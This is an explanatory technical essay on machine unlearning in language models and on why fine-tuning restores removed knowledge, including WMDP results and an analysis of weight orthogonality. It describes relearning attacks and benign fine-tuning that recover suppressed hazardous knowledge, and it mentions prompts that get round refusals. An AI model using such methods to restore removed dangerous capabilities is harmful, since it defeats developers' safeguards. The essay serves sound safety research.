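# Orthogonality between unlearning and later fine-tuning

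## Machine unlearning and the return of removed knowledge

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows selected knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. Most current work concerns large language models, which pick up a lot of unwanted knowledge from web text. Right after unlearning, the model often fails questions about the removed material and does about as well as before on most other things. But ordinary fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model to a particular job, often brings the knowledge back, even when the new data is unrelated to it.

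One explanation for the return of removed knowledge is geometric. Unlearning shifts the model's internal numbers in some direction, and later training can cancel that shift if it moves them along the same line. If so, an unlearning method should make changes *orthogonal* (at right angles) to those of later training, so that later training leaves them alone. Whether this reasoning holds depends first on what unlearning does to a model.

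### Why developers unlearn

Researchers first pursued unlearning in language models to protect privacy and copyright. Models memorize parts of their training text, and *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of a model that outputs a person's social security number and one that reproduces text from the Harry Potter novels. Privacy laws in the European Union and California give people a right to have their data deleted, and a company that has already trained a model on the data cannot comply just by deleting a file. Researchers later extended unlearning to dangerous capabilities, such as helping with explosives, biological and chemical weapons, or cyberattacks (*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*, 2024). Developers already train models to refuse such requests, but users keep finding prompts that get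 round the refusal. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) argues that unlearning is safer because these prompts cannot extract knowledge the model no longer has.

In principle, a developer can remove unwanted data perfectly by discarding the model and training a new one on everything else. The unwanted data is the *forget set*, and the data on which the model should keep performing as before is the *retain set*. Zhang and colleagues define successful unlearning as producing a model that behaves as the retrained one would. A full training run for every deletion request is too expensive, so practical methods adjust the existing model to approximate the retrained one.

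For hazardous knowledge the standard is harder to apply, because developers often do not know which documents taught the model how to do something. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates the goal of imitating retraining from that of *output suppression*, which means making the unwanted outputs improbable while changing the model's other outputs as little as possible. A method can suppress outputs well and still leave the knowledge in the model.

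### The objective and three ways to pursue it

Most of the methods in question start from the same formula. Write θ for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Unlearning looks for weights that minimize

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \gamma\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

The forget loss is low when the model does not show the knowledge and rises when the knowledge returns. The retain loss is low when the model still performs well on the retain set. The number γ sets the balance between the two losses. Methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

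*Gradient ascent* is the simplest unlearning method. Ordinary training raises the probability π(y|x) that the model assigns to a text y following a prompt x. Gradient ascent lowers this probability on the forget set to try to reverse the original training. It does so by minimizing a forget loss, the average of log π(y|x), but this loss has no lower bound. Zhang and colleagues show that the loss keeps pushing just as hard on an example after the model has stopped predicting it, so the model drifts away at a steady rate and soon outputs gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse. Adding a retain loss, which turns the method into *gradient difference*, helps somewhat.

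*Negative preference optimization* (NPO), their own proposal, puts a brake on the same push. Its forget loss is

$$L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1+\rho^{\beta})\big], \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where ρ compares the current probability of a forget-set text with its probability under the original model. Differentiating this gives the gradient-ascent push on each example multiplied by 2ρ^β/(1+ρ^β). That factor equals 1 at the start, when ρ is 1, and shrinks towards zero as the text becomes improbable, so NPO stops pushing where it has already succeeded. As β approaches zero the brake disappears and NPO becomes gradient ascent again.

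*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU), from Li and colleagues, targets the model's internal activations instead of its outputs. Each layer of a language model turns every token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, the activations, and passes them on to the next layer. RMU picks one layer and one random vector z, and trains the model so that the activations h(t) for each token t of forget-set text land near a scaled copy of z:

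$$L_{\text{RMU}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h_\theta(t) - c\,z\rVert^2\big].$$

The scale c is so large that later layers cannot process the oversized, meaningless values they receive. A retain loss keeps the activations on harmless text close to their original values. Li and colleagues found that adjusting weights in three neighbouring layers was enough, so the change is confined to a small part of the network.

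### Training as movement

A model with eight billion weights corresponds to a single point in a space of eight billion dimensions, one per weight. Training moves this point in small steps, each roughly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Suppose the original model is at θ₀ and unlearning moves it to θ₁. The *unlearning update* is u = θ₁ − θ₀. If further training then moves the model to θ₂, the *later update* is d = θ₂ − θ₁, and the final model is at θ₀ + u + d. If d = −u, the model returns to θ₀ and regains the removed knowledge. Real fine-tuning will hardly ever reverse u exactly, but to bring the knowledge back it only has to undo the part of u that was suppressing it.

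A *task vector* is a model's weights after training on a task minus its weights before, and researchers treat it as a direction that represents the task. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* that some unlearning methods rely on negating a task vector, moving the weights opposite to the direction in which training on the unwanted material would move them. The later update d is itself the task vector for whatever task the model's next owner fine-tunes it on.

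Many owners restrict d to part of the space. Low-rank adaptation (*LoRA*) is a popular way to fine-tune with limited computing resources. Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices, and LoRA restricts the change in each matrix to a product BA of one tall, thin matrix and one short, wide one. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a full change involves almost 17 million numbers, while a LoRA change of rank 8 involves 65,536. Attackers have used LoRA to recover removed knowledge, even though it puts most directions out of reach.

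### Three kinds of later training

What a return of knowledge proves depends on the data that brought it back. *Benign fine-tuning* uses data that does not contain the removed knowledge, such as school mathematics problems or news stories to sort by topic. The person doing it usually has no interest in the removed material. If the knowledge comes back all the same, the new data cannot have taught it, and the model must have held it all along. (Researchers have seen recovery even after training only on retained data, and after training on text that shares little with the forget set except its syntax.)

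Training on part of the forget set, or on closely related text, is more often a *relearning attack*, a deliberate attempt to recover the knowledge. It is evidence of hidden knowledge only if the tester then asks about facts that were absent from the attacker's data. Training on the whole forget set helps the attacker most but is the least informative test, because a model that had never been trained on the material would also learn it from that data. A high score afterwards is therefore weak evidence that anything survived unlearning. Feng, Xu and colleagues, in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, raise this objection to the field's usual practice, arguing that some recovery tests put substantial new information into the model.

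### The benchmarks

The usual benchmark for hazardous knowledge is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* contains 3,668 expert-written multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry; another version has 4,157. The questions cover precursors and neighbours of dangerous knowledge, so that publishing them does not reveal the dangerous knowledge itself. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses scores 25%, and a model whose knowledge has been completely removed should score about the same. A rise from 27% to 55% roughly doubles the raw score, but it takes the model from 2 to 30 percentage points above chance, which is a much larger recovery.

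RMU looked very good on this measure. Li and colleagues used it to lower the scores of Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on the cybersecurity ones. The model's score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, though it dropped heavily in virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the forget set. New methods are still evaluated this way; *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for example, reports WMDP and MMLU scores against NPO and RMU.

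*TOFU*, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), makes the comparison with retraining possible. It uses 200 authors invented by GPT-4, with 20 question-and-answer pairs about each. A tester fine-tunes a model on all the pairs, then makes it unlearn 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Since no real text mentions these people, the tester can also train a model on the remaining authors alone and check statistically whether the unlearned model matches it. *MUSE* (2024) uses real text from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books, with a fan encyclopedia as the retain set for the books. It tests separately for word-for-word memory and for knowledge of the content.

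TOFU is limited as a test of durability because the model learned the facts during a brief fine-tuning rather than the long original training, and facts learned that way may be easier to remove.

### Hidden or removed

In 2024 several groups found that the removal was shallow. The first sign came from Li and colleagues, whose own RMU model had passed some demanding checks. Simple classifiers trained on its activations could barely beat chance at picking the right answers, and an automated search for a prompt that would break the model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, while the original model broke in under 50. Yet when they fine-tuned an unlearned model on the cybersecurity forget set, its performance came back. Because they trained on the forget set itself, the model may simply have learned the material again.

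In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) avoided the objection by using data largely unrelated to the removed knowledge. They fine-tuned unlearned models with LoRA on between 5 and 1,000 examples, taken in some runs from the retain set or Wikipedia. According to Wang and colleagues' account of the results, ten unrelated examples were enough to restore most of what unlearning had suppressed.

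*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) uses a strict standard, under which a fact has been removed only if the model's final weights would not be predictably different had the fact been different. For example, a model that has lost the founding year of the World Health Organization, 1948, should have ended up with no predictably different weights if the year had been 1949. To approximate this standard, Deeb and Roger collect facts that give no clue to one another and split them at random into two groups, T and V. They unlearn both groups, retrain the model on T, and measure its accuracy on V. Since knowing T does not help anyone guess V, a rise in accuracy on V means the retraining has recovered knowledge that unlearning had only hidden.

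In their main experiments on Llama 3, a model with eight billion weights, T held 628 facts and V held 157. They tried RMU, gradient difference and training on wrong answers, each tuned to lose at most 5% of the accuracy on retained material. The *recovery rate* is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy on V after the same retraining. For facts from the original training, every method had a recovery rate above 88%.

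The recovery rate does not correct for guessing. If the original model scored 60%, a model that had lost all the knowledge would still score 25% by chance, which counts as a recovery rate of 42%. A rate of 88% would then mean that about four fifths of the above-chance accuracy had returned. Stronger unlearning also did little to prevent recovery. On a set of historical dates, accuracy was still high after retraining even when RMU was strong enough to severely damage the knowledge the model was supposed to keep.

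For invented birthdays, however, which the model had learned by fine-tuning, recovery stayed high for RMU but fell below 35% for the other two methods. Deeb and Roger had only one such dataset, but the contrast is a reason to discount durability results based on TOFU alone. They also point out that the test could miss surviving knowledge if a method hid each fact in a separate part of the network, because retraining on T might then leave V hidden. A high score after retraining is therefore good evidence that knowledge survived, but a low score is weaker evidence that it is gone.

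Later work found the same failure after ordinary fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models unlearned with NPO and RMU on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on AGNews, a set of news stories to classify. As the models improved at the new task, their WMDP scores rose again. RMU had suppressed the knowledge more thoroughly at the start but lost its effect faster. In a small student project, *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, GSM8K training raised an RMU model's score on the biology questions from 28.1% to 69.5%, compared with 73.2% for the original model. The project also warns that higher multiple-choice scores may overstate how much knowledge has returned. After a different intervention, which edited the activations directly, only 40 to 47% of the newly correct answers came with reasoning that supported them. Another model's general ability rose from near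 chance at the same time as its biology score, so the gain may reflect recovery from damage more than the return of biology knowledge.

By 2026, newer unlearning methods withstood fine-tuning better, but not completely. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the T/V test on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, the accuracy of a model treated with RMU rose from 28.7% to 54.6%, close to the original model's 57.6%. With the paper's best combination of newer techniques, accuracy rose only from 25.9% to 31.6%. McKinney and colleagues still find that fine-tuning weakens their method, but they can often restore much of the effect with little computation by adding the saved unlearning update to the weights again.

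## What it means for unlearning to be orthogonal to a later update

McKinney and colleagues could repair a weakened model by adding the unlearning update u to its weights a second time. This suggests that fine-tuning had cancelled part of u, and simple geometry gives the size of that part. It doesn't show whether cancelling u is what brings the knowledge back.

### How much of the update survives

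The *inner product* of u and d multiplies their two entries for each weight and adds up the results. Dividing it by the lengths of u and d gives the cosine of the angle between them:

$$u\cdot d=\sum_i u_i d_i,\qquad \cos(u,d)=\frac{u\cdot d}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}.$$

Each weight contributes a positive amount to the inner product if unlearning and fine-tuning moved it in the same direction, and a negative amount if they moved it in opposite directions. The updates are orthogonal when the inner product is zero. The cosine ranges from −1, for updates in exactly opposite directions, to 1, for updates in the same direction.

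To see how much of u survives, split d into a part along u and a remainder r at right angles to it. The total change from the original model is then

$$u+d=(1-\varphi)\,u+r,\qquad \varphi=-\frac{u\cdot d}{\lVert u\rVert^2}.$$

Here φ is the fraction of u that later training undoes. If u·d is negative, φ is positive and later training has moved the model back towards its original weights. At φ = 1, it has undone all of u. If u·d is zero, φ is zero and later training has undone none of u. If u·d is positive, φ is negative and later training has moved the model further in the direction of unlearning.

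The value of φ depends on both the cosine and the length of d relative to u. At a cosine of −0.4, a later update as long as u undoes 40% of it, and one a tenth as long undoes 4%. Wang and colleagues nevertheless use only the sign, counting an unlearning method as resilient if the cosine is zero or positive. Xiao and colleagues apply the formula for φ to activations instead of weights. Their recovery ratio is the distance that relearning moved the activations back along one direction, divided by the distance that unlearning had moved them away along it.

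### Two counterexamples

The fraction φ is a fact about weights, and a very small model shows how far it can come apart from knowledge. Suppose a model has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and a score for how well it knows the unwanted material:

$$K = 1 + w_1 + w_2.$$

The original model is at (0, 0), where K = 1. Unlearning makes the change u = (−1, 0), which reduces K to 0.

If later training makes the change d = (0, 1), the inner product u·d is 0, so φ is 0 and u remains intact, but K goes back up to 1. All the knowledge has returned through the second weight, which unlearning did not change. The repair that McKinney and colleagues found, adding u again, would also bring K back to 0 here, so its success does not show that fine-tuning had cancelled u.

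If later training instead makes the change d = (1, −1), then u·d = −1 and φ = 1, so later training has undone u completely. But K stays at 0 because the fall in the second weight offsets the rise in the first.

Orthogonality of the two weight changes is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for the knowledge to stay suppressed. Whether it does depends on the inner product of d with the *gradient* of K, the list of rates at which K rises as each weight rises. In this model the gradient is (1, 1), and its inner product with d equals the change in K, which is 1 for d = (0, 1) and 0 for d = (1, −1).

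The two tests agree if unlearning moves straight down the gradient. In that case, u = (−½, −½), and φ equals the amount of knowledge regained for any d. Real unlearning seldom follows such a straight path, because it takes many steps, the retain loss affects each one, and the gradient changes direction along the way. Some methods also leave most weights unchanged. RMU, for instance, changes only a few layers, so any later update confined to the other layers is exactly orthogonal to u, regardless of its effect on the knowledge.

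LoRA can produce the same situation. In a LoRA update BA, the matrix A determines which input directions the update responds to, and B determines what it adds to the layer's output. Some training methods keep the input directions of successive updates orthogonal, which makes the inner product of the updates zero. But *Latent-LoRA* (2026) points out that the B matrices remain unconstrained. An input with components in both sets of directions triggers both updates, and their outputs can reinforce or cancel each other.

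### Four conditions with one name

Researchers use the word "orthogonal" for at least four conditions:

- The two weight changes are orthogonal: u·d = 0.
- The gradient of the forget loss is orthogonal to the later update: ∇F·d = 0, where F is the forget loss.
- The two weight changes are orthogonal when directions count according to their curvature, or to the related Fisher information: uᵀHd = 0, where H is the matrix that supplies the weighting.
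- The activations that the two rounds of training act on are orthogonal.

The gradient condition carries the lesson of the small model over to a real one. For a later update d that is not too long, the forget loss changes by

$$F(\theta_1+d)-F(\theta_1)\approx \nabla F\cdot d+\tfrac12\,d^{\top}\nabla^2F\,d,$$

with both derivatives taken at the unlearned model θ₁. The first term is the slope of F along d. The second is its curvature along d, which comes from the Hessian ∇²F, the matrix of second derivatives. When d is short the slope dominates, so to first order the forget loss stays the same if and only if ∇F·d = 0. A negative value would suppress the knowledge further. (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning*, prove the same equivalence for the retain loss, which they want unlearning to leave alone.)

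*How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) works this out for a single training step on retained text. The step moves the weights against the gradient of the model's error on that text, so its effect on the error for forget-set text depends on the inner product of the two errors' gradients. If the product is positive, the step reduces both errors and undoes some of the forgetting. If it is negative, the step increases the forget-set error, and the model forgets more.

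### After unlearning has converged

The gradient of F can vanish by the end of unlearning. NPO's gradient approaches zero as a text becomes improbable, and RMU's forget loss reaches its minimum when the activations reach their target. When the gradient is zero, every d is orthogonal to it, so the gradient condition rules nothing out and only the curvature term remains.

*Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) applies this argument to networks that learn one task after another. If the first task has converged, its gradient is close to zero and the Hessian determines how much the network forgets. *Why Zeroth-Order Adaptation May Forget Less* (2026) also reduces local forgetting to a quadratic term along the direction of the new training. At a minimum of F, this term cannot be negative, is the same for d and −d, and grows with the square of the distance. For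 unlearning to last at such a point, F must be nearly flat along the directions later training will take.

There is a complication, because most methods minimize F + γR, where R is the retain loss, and not F alone. At a minimum of the sum the two gradients balance, so ∇F = −γ∇R, and neither has to be zero. It follows that

$$\nabla F\cdot d=-\gamma\,\nabla R\cdot d.$$

To first order, a later update that lowers the retain loss then raises the forget loss. The full objective can therefore converge while the forget loss still has a slope, and further training on retained data moves the model up that slope. With gradient ascent, the slope never flattens on its own.

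When both terms are present, the curvature term is larger than the slope term once d is longer than 2|g|/h, where g is the slope and h is the curvature per unit of distance along d.

### Weighting directions by curvature

The expansion around the unlearned model does not contain u at all. To bring u in, start from the original model and let E be its error on forget-set text. The original model learned this text, so E is close to a minimum there. If E is roughly quadratic over the whole region, with Hessian H at the original weights, then

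$$E(\theta_0+u+d)-E(\theta_0+u)\approx u^{\top}Hd+\tfrac12\,d^{\top}Hd.$$

*Towards guarantees for parameter isolation in continual learning* (2023) derives this expression for a series of tasks, with the sum of earlier updates in place of u. The second term is never negative near a minimum, so only the cross term uᵀHd can lower the error and bring the knowledge back. The gradient of E at the unlearned model is approximately Hu, so under these assumptions curvature-weighted orthogonality is another form of the gradient condition.

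The condition uᵀHd = 0 matches plain orthogonality for every d only if u is an eigenvector of H, as it always is when the curvature is the same in all directions. Take E = ½(9w₁² + w₂²), with the original model at w = 0, u = (−1, −1) and d = (1, −1). The inner product u·d is zero, but uᵀHd is −8, and adding d to the unlearned model lowers the error from 5 to 2. The formula assumes that E is quadratic all the way from the original model to the unlearned one. This assumption is weak because unlearning is meant to change the model's behaviour on this text drastically, and RMU in particular pushes activations far outside their normal range.

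*Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Garg, Kolhe and colleagues, 2026) uses the *Fisher information matrix* as the weighting H. This matrix averages the products of the gradients of the model's log-probabilities and measures how strongly a small change in the weights shifts the model's predictions. For a small change v, half of vᵀHv approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions) between the predictions before and after the change. If uᵀHd is negative, d tends to move the predictions back towards those of the original model. For durability, the matrix has to be calculated on forget-set text, because it measures only changes in predictions on the text used to calculate it. The full matrix has one entry for every pair of weights, which is far too many for a language model. Garg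 and colleagues keep only the diagonal, which ignores interactions between weights, and test their method on small image-classification tasks.

Fisher weighting also keeps the definition from depending on the arbitrary scale of the weights. In some networks, you can multiply the weight going into a neuron by 10 and divide the weight coming out by 10 without changing the network's output. Suppose that on such a pair of weights u is (1, 1) and d is (1, −1), which are orthogonal. After the rescaling they are (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1), which are nearly parallel, with a cosine of 0.9998, even though the original, unlearned and fine-tuned models all behave exactly as before.

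Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, explain that the product of a gradient and a weight change, such as ∇F·d, is the same in any coordinates. The inner product of two weight changes is the same only if the weighting matrix changes along with the coordinates. The Fisher matrix changes this way automatically, but the fixed identity matrix behind the plain inner product does not. They also caution that in networks with very many weights, the Fisher matrix assigns zero length to some directions. Practitioners usually fix this by adding a small constant to the diagonal, which breaks the matrix's exact link to predictions.

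### Orthogonal activations

Activations come into the matter because of how a layer learns. A layer multiplies its input activations x by a weight matrix W. As Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, show, the gradient for one training example is δxᵀ, where δ is the error signal from the layers above. Each example therefore changes W only along its own input direction. For two examples, one from the forget set and one from later training, the gradients have the inner product

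$$(\delta_1\cdot\delta_2)\,(x_1\cdot x_2).$$

The two weight updates are orthogonal if either their error signals or their inputs are orthogonal, but only orthogonal inputs keep the later update from changing the layer's output for the forget-set input. A step on the later example changes that output by an amount proportional to δ₂(x₂·x₁), which is zero when the inputs are orthogonal. If only the error signals are orthogonal, the output still changes.

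Within one layer, orthogonal inputs are thus a stronger condition than u·d = 0. *KUDA* (2026) states the condition for whole sets of inputs. If an update lies in the null space of the inputs, so that multiplying it by any of them gives zero, the layer's output on those inputs doesn't change. This guarantee covers only that layer. If later training also changes earlier layers, the inputs change too.

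A developer can choose u but not d, so *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) removes directions common to many texts from the activations and gradients before forming each unlearning step. Training on ordinary text should then have little effect on the part of W that u changed. As in the first counterexample, the knowledge could still come back by a route that u does not block.

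### Why a small cosine proves little

Almost any two directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions is typically about 1/√n, as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains, and *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (2013) gives precise bounds on how far the angle differs from 90 degrees. For a model with 7 billion weights, 1/√n is about 0.000012, so a measured cosine of −0.01, though close to zero, has more than 800 times the magnitude typical of random directions.

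Unlearning would hardly need protecting from random updates, but real updates are not random. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the random case for safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The expected damage is half the update's squared length times the average curvature over all n directions, which is tiny when only a few directions curve sharply. Yet the paper cites experiments in which fewer than 100 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary instructions sharply reduced refusals. Real updates are built from activations, which cluster along a small number of directions. Two random updates within the same 1,000 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.03, so 0.000012 is the wrong baseline for training runs on the same model.

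Cosine similarities between LoRA updates need a separate baseline. *Mostly Reading* (2026) compares LoRA updates trained on different documents and finds an average cosine of 0.0066 over 11,175 pairs. Two LoRA updates driven by identical gradients would have a cosine of only about 0.0018, because each starts from its own random selection of input directions. A small cosine therefore cannot show that two updates contain different things. The same effect can hide a reversal of unlearning. If a rank-8 LoRA update on a matrix with 4,096 input directions reversed u as directly as its random starting directions allowed, its cosine with u would still be only about −0.04.

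Experiments that made updates more orthogonal have found little benefit. *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) combined pairs of LoRA updates in an image generator, with each update trained on one subject, and forced their outputs to be exactly orthogonal. Raters preferred the results to those of a similar method without the constraint only 52.7% of the time.

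*Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing durability. The researchers taught a language model twenty invented facts one at a time, each with a new LoRA update, and then asked it to apply the first nineteen. A penalty on input directions shared between updates cut their average overlap from 0.0076 to 0.0029, on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it, too small a difference to mean much over three runs. The penalty had little overlap to remove, since it was already below 1%, yet the model still failed more than half of the questions. The data used for the later updates mattered far more. In a separate test, teaching ten later facts through varied examples instead of one repeated statement raised accuracy on an earlier fact by 37.6 percentage points.

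## Why later training reverses overlapping updates

Making updates more orthogonal did little in those experiments, but none of them involved unlearning. The case for orthogonal unlearning rests on a more specific argument:

1. Later training moves the weights in structured directions, not random ones.
2. Standard unlearning moves them along some of the same directions.
3. Later training reverses the shared part of the unlearning update.
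4. Only the rest of the update survives.
5. For the forgetting to last, the rest of the update has to produce it.

Steps 1 to 4 are about weights. Step 5 is about knowledge, which can come apart from the weights, as the two-weight model showed.

### Directions that training runs have in common

The idea that training keeps to a few directions comes from work on classifiers. Gur-Ari (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, found that the gradient soon lies almost entirely within the few directions where the loss curves most sharply, which number about as many as the classes. These directions stay mostly the same for long stretches of training. *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces* (2023) extends the idea to pretrained language models and estimates each task's subspace from checkpoints saved during fine-tuning. But a few checkpoints can span only a few dimensions, so the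 subspace's small size is weak evidence on its own that fine-tuning keeps to a few directions.

*The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (2025) has stronger evidence that different tasks share directions. It takes 500 LoRA updates to the language model Mistral-7B, trained on different tasks, and finds that 16 or fewer directions per layer hold most of the information in them. (If many of the updates started from the same random matrix, that would explain some of the overlap.)

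Training can reduce the loss without moving along the directions where the gradient is large. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) tests this by restricting a network's steps after a period of normal training. The loss stops falling when the steps keep only their component along the sharpest directions, but falls as it does in ordinary training when that component is removed. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) reports the same result for local SGD, in which several machines train copies of a model and periodically average them. An unlearning update that avoided only the few sharpest directions would therefore still overlap with the updates from later training.

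As for step 2, Xiao and colleagues find that unlearning mostly changes activations along the directions in which they already vary most. In *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]*, for example, another group found that unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" also made the model unlearn "The capital of Italy is Rome", about 75% as strongly. The effect hardly carried over to languages with other alphabets, so the group suspects that the model was mostly forgetting how to read the English word "capital". If so, any later training text that uses the word would help restore that ability.

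### How an unlearning update decays

Step 3 follows from a simple model of fine-tuning. Suppose the fine-tuning loss is quadratic, with its minimum at θ* and Hessian H:

$$L(\theta)=\tfrac12(\theta-\theta^*)^{\top}H(\theta-\theta^*).$$

Earlier, H described the error on forget-set text. Here it belongs to the later task. If the training steps are very small, the weights follow *gradient flow*, a continuous slide down the gradient:

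$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-H(\theta-\theta^*),\qquad \theta(t)-\theta^*=e^{-Ht}\big(\theta(0)-\theta^*\big).$$

Time t is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. The matrix e^(−Ht) shrinks the distance to the minimum separately along each eigenvector of H, by a factor e^(−λt), where λ is the curvature in that direction. Fine-tuning starts at the unlearned model, θ₀ + u, so the total displacement from the original model is

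$$\theta(t)-\theta_0=e^{-Ht}u+(I-e^{-Ht})(\theta^*-\theta_0).$$

The first term is what remains of the unlearning update. The second term is the movement that the same fine-tuning would have caused in the original model, and it doesn't contain u.

For example, suppose two directions have curvatures 10 and 0.1, u = (1, 1), and training stops at t = 0.5. Then e^(−5), or about 0.7%, of the unlearning update survives in the sharp direction, and e^(−0.05), or 95%, survives in the flat one. If the original model was already at the minimum, so that the second term vanishes, the fraction φ of u that later training has undone is 52%. This is an average of nearly complete reversal in the sharp direction and very little in the flat one. The knowledge is therefore back if the sharp direction was suppressing it, but the model still doesn't show it if the flat direction was.

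This derivation doesn't use the forget set. Fine-tuning gradually reverses u because u moved the model along directions that matter to the new task, whether or not that task is related to the forget set.

In the limiting case, the later task's loss is perfectly flat along u, so Hu = 0 and e^(−Ht)u = u for any length of training. Every training step is also exactly orthogonal to u, since u·H(θ − θ*) = (Hu)·(θ − θ*) = 0. A developer who chooses u along directions where the loss on later tasks is flat therefore gets orthogonality without changing the later update.

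Xiao and colleagues derive the first term for ordinary discrete steps, assuming that the original model is already at the minimum of the later loss. This assumption is reasonable for a relearning attack, which uses text the original model had learned. It is less reasonable for school mathematics, which the original model has not fully learned, so the second term matters there.

### Relearning in small networks

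*Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories* (Hinton and Plaut, 1987) reported this kind of reversal in a small network. Hinton and Plaut taught the network 100 random pairings of inputs and outputs, disrupted them by teaching it five new ones, and then retrained it on some of the original 100. Early in the retraining, the pairings they left out improved almost as much as the ones they included, even when they included only ten. The pairings were random, so those ten contained no information about the other ninety. Hinton and Plaut's explanation is that each pairing is spread over many weights, and retraining on a few pairings pushes all the weights back towards their old values. They add that in a simple linear network the effect disappears if the inputs are orthogonal.

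In a linear network, completely relearning some pairings removes the part of the weight displacement that lies along their inputs and leaves the rest, as e^(−Ht) does when t goes to infinity. Earlier work had shown that this also improves the other pairings if the weights have drifted at random. But *Falling towards Forgetfulness* (Stone and Jupp, 2008) proves that if the weights have instead shrunk towards zero, relearning some pairings makes the others worse on average. Stone and Jupp confirmed this in simulations with 100 pairings, half of them relearned.

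In both cases relearning brings the weights closer to their original values. After shrinkage, however, relearning removes a part of the displacement that had been partly offsetting the harm from the part that stays. Later training can therefore reverse the shared part of an update without restoring the rest of the knowledge. The proof covers only linear networks with random pairings, but it means step 3 does not by itself explain why knowledge returns.

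### Repair or opposition

The two terms of the displacement correspond to two explanations of why fine-tuning on harmless data restores removed knowledge. In one, called *repair*, unlearning damages something that the later task also uses, such as the model's ability to process the word "capital". Fine-tuning repairs the damage, and the removed knowledge comes back as a side effect. This could happen even if the original model had nothing to learn from the new data.

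The other explanation is *opposition*, in which training on the new task pushes the weights against u and would do so even in a model that never went through unlearning.

An experiment could separate the two parts by fine-tuning both the original model and the unlearned model on the same data in the same order. In the quadratic model, the original model's update equals the second term, and subtracting it from the unlearned model's update leaves the repair, −(I − e^(−Ht))u. Adding each part separately to the unlearned model would then show which one restores the knowledge. Repeating the fine-tuning on a model retrained without the forget set would show whether the new data itself taught the material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) notes that harmless fine-tuning should ideally not recover the removed content in such a model.

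Wang and colleagues come close to this design by fine-tuning both the original model and the unlearned models on six tasks. The table shows WMDP accuracy, averaged over three points during fine-tuning.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | During fine-tuning, across six tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64% | 63–64% |
| Unlearned with NPO | 48% | 52–55% |
| Unlearned with RMU | 32% | 58–59% |

The fine-tuning added no measurable knowledge to the original model. In the unlearned models, fine-tuning on tasks as different as mathematics and judging the tone of film reviews restored nearly the same amount of knowledge. Both results fit repair better than opposition, since the effect of opposition should vary from task to task. They aren't conclusive, because the original model already knew the material and had little room to show a gain.

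The same group's weight measurements are harder to interpret. NPO's unlearning update and the original model's fine-tuning update had a cosine of −0.92, so they seem almost directly opposed. When the group fine-tuned the NPO model itself, the update had a cosine of −0.41 with the unlearning update, so it partly reversed it. But its cosine with the original model's fine-tuning update was only 0.16, and the two fine-tuning updates should be much more similar if opposition dominated. Wang and colleagues expected a negative cosine in the original model because they reasoned that fine-tuning alone cannot achieve unlearning, but that reasoning is equally consistent with a cosine of zero.

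Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, trained very small two-layer networks to recognize logical formulas made of several clauses, with each clause standing for one piece of knowledge. They erased one clause from each network and then fine-tuned the network only on the other clauses. Within 60 passes through the data, 83% of the networks could detect the missing clause again after erasure by negating a task vector, and 46% could after erasure by gradient ascent.

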